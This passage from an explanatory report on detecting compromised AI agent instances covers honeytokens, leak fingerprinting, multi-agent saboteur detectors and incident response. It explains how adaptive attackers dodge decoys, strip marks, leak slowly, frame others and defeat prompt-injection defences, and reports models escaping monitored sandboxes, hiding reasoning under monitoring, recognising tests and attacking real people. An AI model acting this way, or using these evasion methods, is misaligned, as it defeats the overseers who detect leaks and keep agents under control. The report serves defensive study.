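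A unique secret that someone uses outside the company is much stronger evidence. Suppose the company plants a sixteen-character key in C's private folder and nowhere else, and a stranger tries it. An honest instance has practically no chance of producing that key by accident, so having 9,999 of them barely weakens the evidence. The key could still have leaked another way, such as through a stolen backup of the folder or a theft of the company's list of marks. If one honest instance in a million lost its key that way, we would expect about 0.01 false alarms among 9,999 instances, and the chance that the alarm pointed to a compromised instance would be about 99%.

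The one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration. The company should base its own estimate on how well it guards its backups and its list of marks, because a single theft of the list could expose every key. If keys belonging to many unrelated instances are used on the same day, the company should suspect that the list was stolen.

### A second, different mark

When an alarm is weak, the company can give the same suspect another piece of bait and see whether it surfaces too. If two alarms each have a false-alarm rate of 0.79% and their errors are independent, an honest run sets off both about 0.006% of the time. Among 9,999 honest runs, that is about 0.6 false double alarms. If the compromised run always sets off both, a double alarm has about a 62% chance of being real, compared with 1% for a single alarm.

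The two tests' errors will not be independent if the second test repeats the first. Payments to a new supplier, for example, will keep setting off the same allowlist alarm. The second mark should therefore be of a different kind and in a different place. If an instance called a honeytool, the company could plant a unique key in that instance's folder and wait for someone to try it.

### Detectors that watch behaviour

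How the suspect works with other agents may also be evidence. Researchers have built several detectors for teams in which one agent is secretly working against the rest.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, placed one saboteur in teams of agents that all ran GPT-4o-mini. The saboteur might invent facts, push the team towards a slightly different problem, argue for a poor solution, or waste time with needless checks. In teams without a leader, invented facts cut the share of programming problems solved from 84% to 55%. Needless checks hardly affected accuracy in most tests, but on one set of general-knowledge questions they increased the text the team processed by 68%.

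The detector AgentXposed estimates six personality traits, including honesty, from each agent's messages and watches for changes. It then asks follow-up questions modelled on a police interrogation technique. In one set of tests against saboteurs that argued for poor solutions, it found 77.5% of the saboteurs, and 84% of its accusations were correct. Those figures would fit 31 saboteurs found out of 40, with six honest agents accused. Every team in these attack tests had a saboteur, so a far smaller share of accusations would be correct in a fleet where compromised instances are rare.

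G-Safeguard represents the team as a network, with agents as points and messages as the lines between them. A *graph neural network*, a model that learns from such networks, is trained on examples of attacks and then labels the likely attackers. BlindGuard works on similar networks but needs no labelled attacks, which is useful because real examples are scarce (*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, 2025).

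*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer detector, AcMAS, which uses the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while writing. AcMAS records them at the end of each reply and flags the reply if their direction differs too much from the average for known honest work. Xu, Tan and colleagues tested all three detectors on three kinds of attack, using five datasets, first with agents taking turns in fixed rounds and then with agents working at their own pace.

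| Detector | Fixed rounds: attackers caught | Fixed rounds: honest agents flagged | Own pace: attackers caught | Own pace: honest agents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | 78–82% | 20–26% | 49–55% | 45–50% |
| BlindGuard | 59–63% | 30–35% | 37–42% | 52–56% |
| AcMAS | 93–95% | 4–6% | 92–94% | 5–7% |

In the tests without fixed rounds, BlindGuard flagged honest agents more often than attackers, so a flag was weak evidence that an agent was honest. G-Safeguard did little better than chance. The developers of a rival system ran these tests and chose attacks that look like normal messages. A separate reproduction, *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026), found that BlindGuard moderately reduced the spread of bad information among agents representing users in a recommendation system. Most fleets work without fixed rounds, though,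 so the weaker results are probably more relevant.

Even AcMAS would be a poor way to search a whole fleet. If it catches 95% of attackers and flags 5% of honest agents, then in 10,000 runs with one attacker it raises about 500 false alarms, and the chance that a given alarm is real is about 0.2%. AcMAS is much more useful once a mark has narrowed the search. If a coded document has left five suspects, one of which is the leaker, an AcMAS alarm raises the chance that the flagged instance is the leaker from 20% to about 83%.

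AcMAS needs access to the model's activations, so it works with open models but usually not with models that another company hosts. Xu and colleagues also leave open what happens when an attacker shifts the activations gradually.

None of these experiments tested for leaks. An instance that does its work well while leaking the price file might look normal to its teammates. A detector may also flag an instance with an ordinary fault. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that tests of these network-based detectors have concentrated on attacks rather than harmless causes of failure, such as outdated information. An instance working from last month's price file might disagree with its whole team for that reason alone.

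### Evidence the defender could have forged

An outside service may not trust the company's evidence. The company created every mark and has a copy of each marked file, so it could have leaked the document reader's file itself and blamed the vendor. *Asymmetric fingerprinting* prevents this by leaving the recipient with a marked copy that the sender has never fully seen. The sender can recognise the copy if it leaks but can't forge it beforehand.

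Tardos codes allow a subtler kind of cheating, because an instance's score depends on biases that only the company knows. *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme Based on Tardos Codes* (Charpentier, Fontaine and colleagues, 2010) shows that a dishonest company could wait for a copy to surface and then change the biases until an innocent recipient looked guilty.

The trick works because an innocent recipient's bits usually match the leaked copy at more than half of the positions. Most of these matches earn few points because nearly everyone has the same bit there. If the company replaces the bias at such a position with a new random one, the match may look like a rare coincidence and earn many more points. In an example with 1,000 positions and three leakers, changing 20–30% of the biases gave ten randomly chosen innocent recipients higher scores than the leakers originally had. The new biases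 follow the same distribution as genuine ones, so a judge who looked only at the biases would notice nothing wrong.

Charpentier and colleagues propose a protocol that prevents both kinds of cheating:

1. For each position, the company prepares a list of encrypted bits. With a bias of 0.3 and ten bits in the list, three are 1s and seven are 0s. It publishes the lists in a directory that nobody can alter, which fixes the biases.
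2. The recipient picks one bit from each list without seeing the contents. An exchange of encrypted messages lets the recipient unlock that bit without the company learning which one it was.
3. The recipient reveals some of its bits to the company, without knowing which ones. The company uses these to draw up a list of suspects for a judge if a copy surfaces.

The company also needs additional encryption to put the hidden codeword into the recipient's copy without seeing it. This scheme would be pointless between a company and its own instances, because the company controls the machines that would hold an instance's secrets. It makes more sense with an outside vendor if the two might end up in court.

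The company can provide part of this protection more simply by depositing a sealed copy of its marks, recipients and biases with a third party before it sends out any marked files. It then can't change the record to suit an accusation. The company could still leak the vendor's copy itself, so the vendor has to trust it not to.

### What to do first

Pausing an instance requires much less evidence than accusing a vendor. If an alarm has a 1 in 80 chance of being real, there are 79 needless pauses for every useful one. Pausing is still worthwhile if a leak would do more than 79 times as much harm as a needless pause. A ten-minute pause is probably justified at those odds when the customer list is at stake, but a formal complaint to the model provider would not be.

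When the company decides to act, this order protects both its data and the evidence:

1. **Preserve the context and logs.** Copy the instance's context, tool calls and memory entries to a place that no agent can change. Shutting the instance down first could destroy the text that explains what it did. If the company already archives this material, the step takes seconds. If it would take much longer, the next step shouldn't wait.
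2. **Revoke its credentials.** Cancel the instance's access to files and tools. The company should also replace any real password or key that the instance could read, because a thief may already have a copy.
3. **Isolate the instance.** Block its network access, its messages to other agents and its writes to shared memory. It can stay paused while the investigation continues.
4. **Find what it read.** Work back from the first contact with the bait to the email, web page or note that led to it. Move that item out of reach of other agents, but keep a copy as evidence.
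5. **Check its siblings.** Look for every other instance that read the same item, used the same tool or ran on the same weights. Some may have leaked real files without ever touching any bait.

When agents depend on each other, isolating one can keep the others from finishing their tasks. Xu and colleagues tested a team of five specialists that answered questions by finding and combining documents. When G-Safeguard removed the agents it flagged, the team finished 68% of its tasks, down from 96%. A new instance could take over the missing role once the company has removed whatever text compromised the old one.

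AcMAS avoids the loss by pushing a suspect's activations back towards normal, and the team finished 96% of its tasks. This is less suitable for a suspected leaker, because the instance would keep its access to confidential files and changing its behaviour could hide the cause before the investigator finds it.

### Watching longer or stopping at once

Stopping a suspect immediately may prevent the investigator from learning who was receiving the files. The attacker will notice that the instance has stopped and may abandon the other compromised instances, which then have no reason to touch new bait. Stoll and his colleagues learned of the third party in America because they let their intruder carry on, but he kept attacking other computers in the meantime.

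Waiting is riskier with agents because they work quickly. Thieves who stole keys from one honeypot fleet tried them within ten seconds, too fast for a person to read an alert and step in. OpenAI's on-call team let a test continue despite an alert, and within eleven days agents began escaping their sandboxes.

The company should keep watching a suspect instance only if it can no longer reach anything valuable. The company can revoke the instance's real credentials, replace the files it can open with marked decoys, and block every route out except the one being monitored. Software should stop the instance automatically if it tries another route, and the company should set a deadline for ending the watch. If the company can't separate the instance from real customer data, it should stop the instance at once and search the logs for other leakers.

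## When the adversary expects the trap

Leak tracing works best on leakers who don't know about it. An adaptive adversary may leave suspicious files alone, reword what it steals, leak it a little at a time, or use a mark to frame another instance. The company can make each of these harder, but researchers have rarely tested these defences against attackers who adapt.

### Leaving the bait alone

An agent that recognises a decoy and avoids it sets off no alarm. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* describes a November 2026 test with a version of ARTEX, the attack tool that one thief in Moore's investigation used. The agents started with limited permissions in a replica Amazon cloud environment with nine traps and real routes to protected data. They touched at least one trap in each of the 59 runs.

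| Model running ARTEX | Median time to first trap | Runs that reached a goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 min 31 s | 1 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 min 46 s | 2 of 10 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 min 43 s | 5 of 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 min 54 s | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 min 6 s | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 min 36 s | 0 of 10 |

Tracebit sells canaries, so it had an interest in this result, and it also chose where to put the traps. If an agent came across all nine traps and had a 70% chance of avoiding each, it would still touch at least one in 96% of runs (1 − 0.7⁹). We can therefore learn little from the test about how well a single decoy would work.

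ARTEX also searches widely. In one real intrusion, an agent using it listed more than 110,000 entries in a company's directory of users and machines. A hijacked instance that follows one instruction, such as sending out the price file, doesn't need to explore and may never encounter a decoy.

The position of a decoy matters. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) first put decoys beside a page that exposed a real key. In two sessions, a small model ignored the decoys, took the real key and exported the protected records in six requests. Ghifiardi then replaced the real key with a fake one. Another small model used the fake key in 19 of 20 sessions, though its instructions had told it where to look. Removing the real key stopped every export, whether or not the fake key was there, so the fake key served only to identify the attacker.

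Some decoys are easy to recognise. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that an attack agent called Rouxii correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt listed signs to look for, and 19% of the time without the list. These honeypots run published software, so attackers can study their quirks. A working key to an empty account is harder to recognise, because the cloud provider issued it like any other key. A thief who tries the key can find out that the account is empty, but trying it sets off the alarm.

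In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) show how hard it is to check bait without touching it. They told ARTEX to distrust conveniently placed shortcuts and to verify what it found, but it still reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks. In five of those 30, its report called another item a decoy. In one case, ARTEX decided that an administrator's password was fake because the login failed, then reported a planted key from the same file as real. If the password had been a honeytoken, the failed login would have raised the alarm.

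A stronger model may be harder to fool. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. The defence still reduced its successful break-ins from 26 of 40 tasks to 5, because the attacker only had to touch a decoy, not believe it. The reduction can't be credited to the decoys alone, since the defence also watched for ordinary attack traffic. When it identified an attacker, it sent all of that attacker's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. Roh and colleagues gave neither attacker a procedure for detecting deception, so their results may not hold for an attacker that has one.

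### Suspecting a test

Models increasingly suspect that somebody is testing them. In a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), as reported in the Chinese news article *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

Anthropic's own audit used a stricter measure, counting only transcripts where awareness of a test seemed to affect something the model did. It counted 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

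A model that suspects a test may still not recognise the honeytoken. It might conclude from an oddly tidy task that the whole situation is artificial, yet not know which of ten keys is fake. The 96% figure therefore doesn't contradict Tracebit's result.

Suspicion doesn't always make a model more careful either, since an agent that thinks everything around it is fake has little reason to avoid a decoy. In July 2026, during one of AISI's security evaluations, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated, and attacked them.

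An instance's suspicion can still mislead a company that tests its own fleet. If the instance behaves well only because the task looks like a test, a clean result is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary work. The company should therefore plant bait among the files and messages its instances handle every day, instead of setting up a special exercise.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that monitoring methods other than bait are getting weaker, which is a reason to keep using bait even if some agents learn to avoid it. In one experiment, AISI told models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, so about 16% of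 all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor had to judge whether each action looked suspicious, whereas a honeytoken triggers an alarm without that judgement if the agent touches it.

### Rewriting the mark

A leaker who can't find a mark may still destroy it by summarising, translating or encoding the text. Chauhan and Revankar compared ways of detecting attempts to extract credentials from a small open model, Qwen-7B. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

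| What the detector looks for | AUROC | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The exact credential in the reply | 0.73 | 8% |
| A close match, allowing some changed characters | 0.80 | 11% |
| Text with a similar meaning | 0.90 | 9% |
| A pattern in the model's activations | 0.998 | 1.5% |

The first three detectors check what the model writes, so an encoded credential can get past them. The fourth, an *activation probe*, examines the numbers inside the model after it has processed the whole prompt but before it writes anything. The probe uses a small neural network to measure how far these numbers differ from those for 500 harmless prompts. Encoding the credential doesn't help the attacker evade the probe, because the model does the encoding only when it writes its reply.

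The probe uses the numbers the model computes at the end of the prompt, where the model can draw on both the credential and the attacker's instruction. The model processes text in order, so the numbers at the credential's own position can't reflect an instruction that comes later.

The score of 0.998 comes from a laboratory test in which Chauhan and Revankar put the credentials into the prompts themselves, so they knew where to look. They did not test whether a probe trained on one model works on another, and they caution that such high scores need independent replication. The attacks came from public collections and a set of encodings, not from anyone trying to fool the probe. Even at the measured false alarm rate, 10,000 harmless runs would produce about 150 false alarms.

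The probe also works only while the company can see inside the model. Once a memo is on a public forum, its text is the only evidence left, so the probe can't help. To trace the memo to an instance, the company needs a mark that has survived in the text.

Facts survive rewriting better than wording does. Most of SemTrace's coded facts survived a paraphrase, but that paraphrase was not designed to remove them. A leaker who expects marks can leave out every detail that seems unnecessary. If the leaker's summary preserves only three of a document's ten two-way choices, about 125 agents in a fleet of a thousand remain suspects.

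The company can respond by varying details that whoever receives the leak would want. One copy of a supplier summary could give the date a contract begins, and another the date it ends. Both dates are true, survive translation, and would be useful to a rival planning a competing bid. The leaker can remove the mark only by sending the rival a less useful summary. This won't work when the recipient wants only the gist, as with a reporter who needs to know whether the company is raising its prices.

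Encoding is less of a problem for a working decoy key, which the thief still has to decode before trying it.

### Leaking a little at a time

A patient leaker can send out a secret in pieces too small for a text search to recognise. A random sixteen-character key contains about 95 bits, and each bit revealed halves the number of possible keys. If an agent reveals one character per message, each message gives away about 6 bits and may look harmless on its own.

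Chauhan and Revankar's answer is NIMBUS, which scores each reply and keeps a running total for the conversation. A trained model compares how well the reply fits the real secret with how well it fits 16 others. The score is about zero if the reply fits the real secret no better than the others, and approaches its maximum of log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits, if it fits the real one far better. NIMBUS blocks the reply that brings the total to a set limit. Reaching a limit of 10 bits takes at least three replies.

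The test of this limit used 50 invented conversations, each with 20 turns, of which four to eight leaked a little. NIMBUS caught 90% of the attacks, typically around the ninth turn, and blocked no harmless conversations. A honeytoken detector that checked each turn separately caught 6%. With only 50 conversations, the true rate for NIMBUS could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. The attacks NIMBUS missed came early in short conversations that ended before the total reached the limit.

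An attacker could also restart the conversation to reset the total. To prevent this, the company could keep one total for each secret across all its sessions and instances, but small errors would then add up. If honest replies scored 0.01 bits each on average, a fleet would reach the 10-bit limit after a thousand replies. The company could gradually reduce old scores to avoid this, but a leaker who was slow enough could then stay below the limit indefinitely.

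Unique marks are better suited to rare leaks because they don't depend on how often the leaker acts. The copy of Alberta's voter list that surfaced in 2026 had been with the party since 2025, and its fake names still identified it. The company should keep its record of each mark for as long as the marked file is worth stealing, even after replacing the mark.

### Turning marks against the company

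Suppose D wants to leak the customer list without being caught. If D can get C's copy, it can leak that one, and the mark will point to C. D can't guess a sixteen-character mark, so it needs access to C's copy or to the company's private list of marks. A short code made of wording choices gives less protection, because almost any pattern may match somebody's copy. The same problem arises when leakers pool their copies.

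*Rotation*, or regularly replacing marks, can help expose the framing. The company gives C a newly marked copy by a route that D can't read. If the next leak has C's old mark, someone is probably working from an old copy, and C is a less likely source. One such leak doesn't clear C, because C may have kept its old copy too. If the leak has the new mark, it came from C or from something that can still read C's files.

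A token that automatically blocks requests creates a different risk. An outsider who learns the token could email it to the company's support address, and every instance that read the email would stop, which could halt customer service.

This attack would also reveal the theft, since nobody outside the company should know the token. If the token first appears in an incoming email, the instance that read the email probably hasn't left its sandbox, and the company should look for whoever obtained the token. The check could raise an alert for tokens in incoming mail without blocking the instance, if it can reliably identify where the text came from.

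Giving each instance its own token can limit the damage further. If a token blocks only its own instance and raises an alert anywhere else, an outsider who steals one can stop only that instance. But an instance that escapes and reads another's token will keep running until somebody responds to the alert.

The company should retire a token after any alarm, because copies may remain in logs and error messages. It should also replace tokens on a schedule, since a thief may have taken one without setting off an alarm. Retired tokens can still raise alerts, but they should no longer block anything.

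Attackers may also forge the alarm. Ghifiardi tested a system that cut off a client's access when a decoy server reported an attack. The system accepted reports only from the decoy server's address, required a secret signature, and rejected any report more than 30 seconds old or already received. It refused the forged and repeated reports in the test. When a real report cut off the attacker, another client still completed all 100 of its requests.

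The same work shows why the response should be brief and easy to reverse. In a separate trial, an honest agent had the correct key in its prompt but chose the one that looked leaked, and lost its access. An attacker might also lead honest agents to bait. Ghifiardi's system restored access after 15 minutes, so such a mistake would cause a short interruption.

### What an adaptive test must include

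Similar defences have often failed once attackers adapted. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and *jailbreaks* (attempts by users to get round a model's safety rules). Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

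Two of the 12 relied on a secret, as honeytokens do. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails, the text has probably taken control of it. Nasr and colleagues found wording that passed this check and still redirected the model, so they did not need to learn the key.

The other was MELON, the detector that reruns an agent's actions. Attacks that used no knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time, rising to 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. Keeping the design secret would therefore have given little protection.

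A company can publish the whole design of a honeytoken system and still keep the tokens' values and locations secret. These are better secrets to rely on than the design because the company can change them. But Data Sentinel's failure is still a warning that an attack can succeed without guessing the secret. An agent can email a real file to an approved contact without ever touching a token.

Nasr and colleagues' standard for a convincing test has several parts:

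- The attacker knows how the defence works.
- The attacker can revise an attack after each failure and has plenty of computing power.
- The test uses several kinds of attack, including attacks by skilled people. On one subset of their tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers as a group succeeded every time.
- Someone checks the successful attacks by hand, because automatic graders can be wrong.

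Testers of honeytokens should also give the attacker a practice copy of the system, with different tokens in different places. A silent honeytoken gives an intruder no feedback, but a determined attacker could install the same product and rehearse on it. Testers should count both the thefts that raised no alarm and the alarms that pointed to the wrong instance.

| Test | Attack used | What an adaptive test would add |
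|---|---|---|
| Tracebit | A version of ARTEX with six models | Attackers who have studied the traps and changed ARTEX to avoid them |
| Roh and colleagues | Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, told to distrust shortcuts | A procedure for spotting decoys, and attackers that change identity |
| Ghifiardi | Small models looking for a key | Stronger models that know a leaked key may be bait |
| Anthropic's replay | Recordings of sandbox escapes | Agents that meet the block and try again |
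| AgentShield | 48 handwritten attacks, some by an attacker who knew the design | People and software that revise each attack after it fails |
| Chauhan and Revankar | Public attacks and a set of encodings | Attacks designed to fool the probe |

AgentShield's test comes closest to the standard, but it used a fixed set of attacks. The high detection rates in these tests are therefore best read as results against attackers who had not prepared for the system they were attacking.

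### What deterrence remains

An attacker who knows that marks exist, but not where they are, has to treat every useful file as a possible trap. This slows people down. *Rouxii* (2026) describes the Tularosa study of 130 professional *red-teamers*, who break into systems to test them. Those told that deception might be present made less progress and worked harder, even when they couldn't reliably identify the decoys. AI agents may react differently, because they don't share people's fatigue or fear of getting caught.

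The effect on a rational attacker depends on how much getting caught would cost. Suppose a fraction *q* of the keys in a folder are fake, a real key is worth *v* to the attacker, and touching a fake one costs *c*. Trying a random key is worthwhile if

(1 − *q*) × *v* > *q* × *c*

If eight of ten keys are fake, trying one at random is worthwhile for an attacker only if a real key is worth more than four times what the attacker loses by getting caught. With only one fake, that threshold drops to a ninth of the loss. When eight are fake, an attacker who keeps trying keys at random until one works will try an average of 2.7 fakes first. Like the earlier formula for catching a thief, these figures don't hold if the attacker can tell which keys are real.

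Unlike a spy who has spent months getting into a network, a hijacked instance has almost nothing to lose if caught, because it is following someone else's instructions and will end with its task anyway. The attacker may not mind losing it either if there are a thousand others to hijack. The company can give each instance different decoys in different places, so that sacrificing one instance teaches the attacker little about the rest.

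Bluffing can also add to the attacker's doubts. One of Tracebit's nine traps was a fake security report that listed resources with real weaknesses and called them honeypots. Attackers would leave those resources alone if they believed the report. With all nine traps in place, agents reached a goal in 11 of 59 runs, compared with 58 of 60 without traps. Tracebit tested the traps together, so it's unclear how much of this drop came from the bluff.

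Tracebit also plants text that asks for something a model's safety rules forbid, which makes the model stop working. Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, points out that this works only on models with such rules, and expects more attackers to use models without them. A model without these rules could read the text and carry on, but touching the trap would still set off the alarm.

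Announcing the marks to the company's agents also has a drawback. In a test included in AISI's findings, OpenAI told agents that a monitor was watching, and they wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning. An investigator might later need that reasoning to work out why an instance opened a decoy. The company could instead tell outsiders and suppliers that its files contain marks and leave the agents' instructions unchanged, though instances that read the company's public website would still find out.
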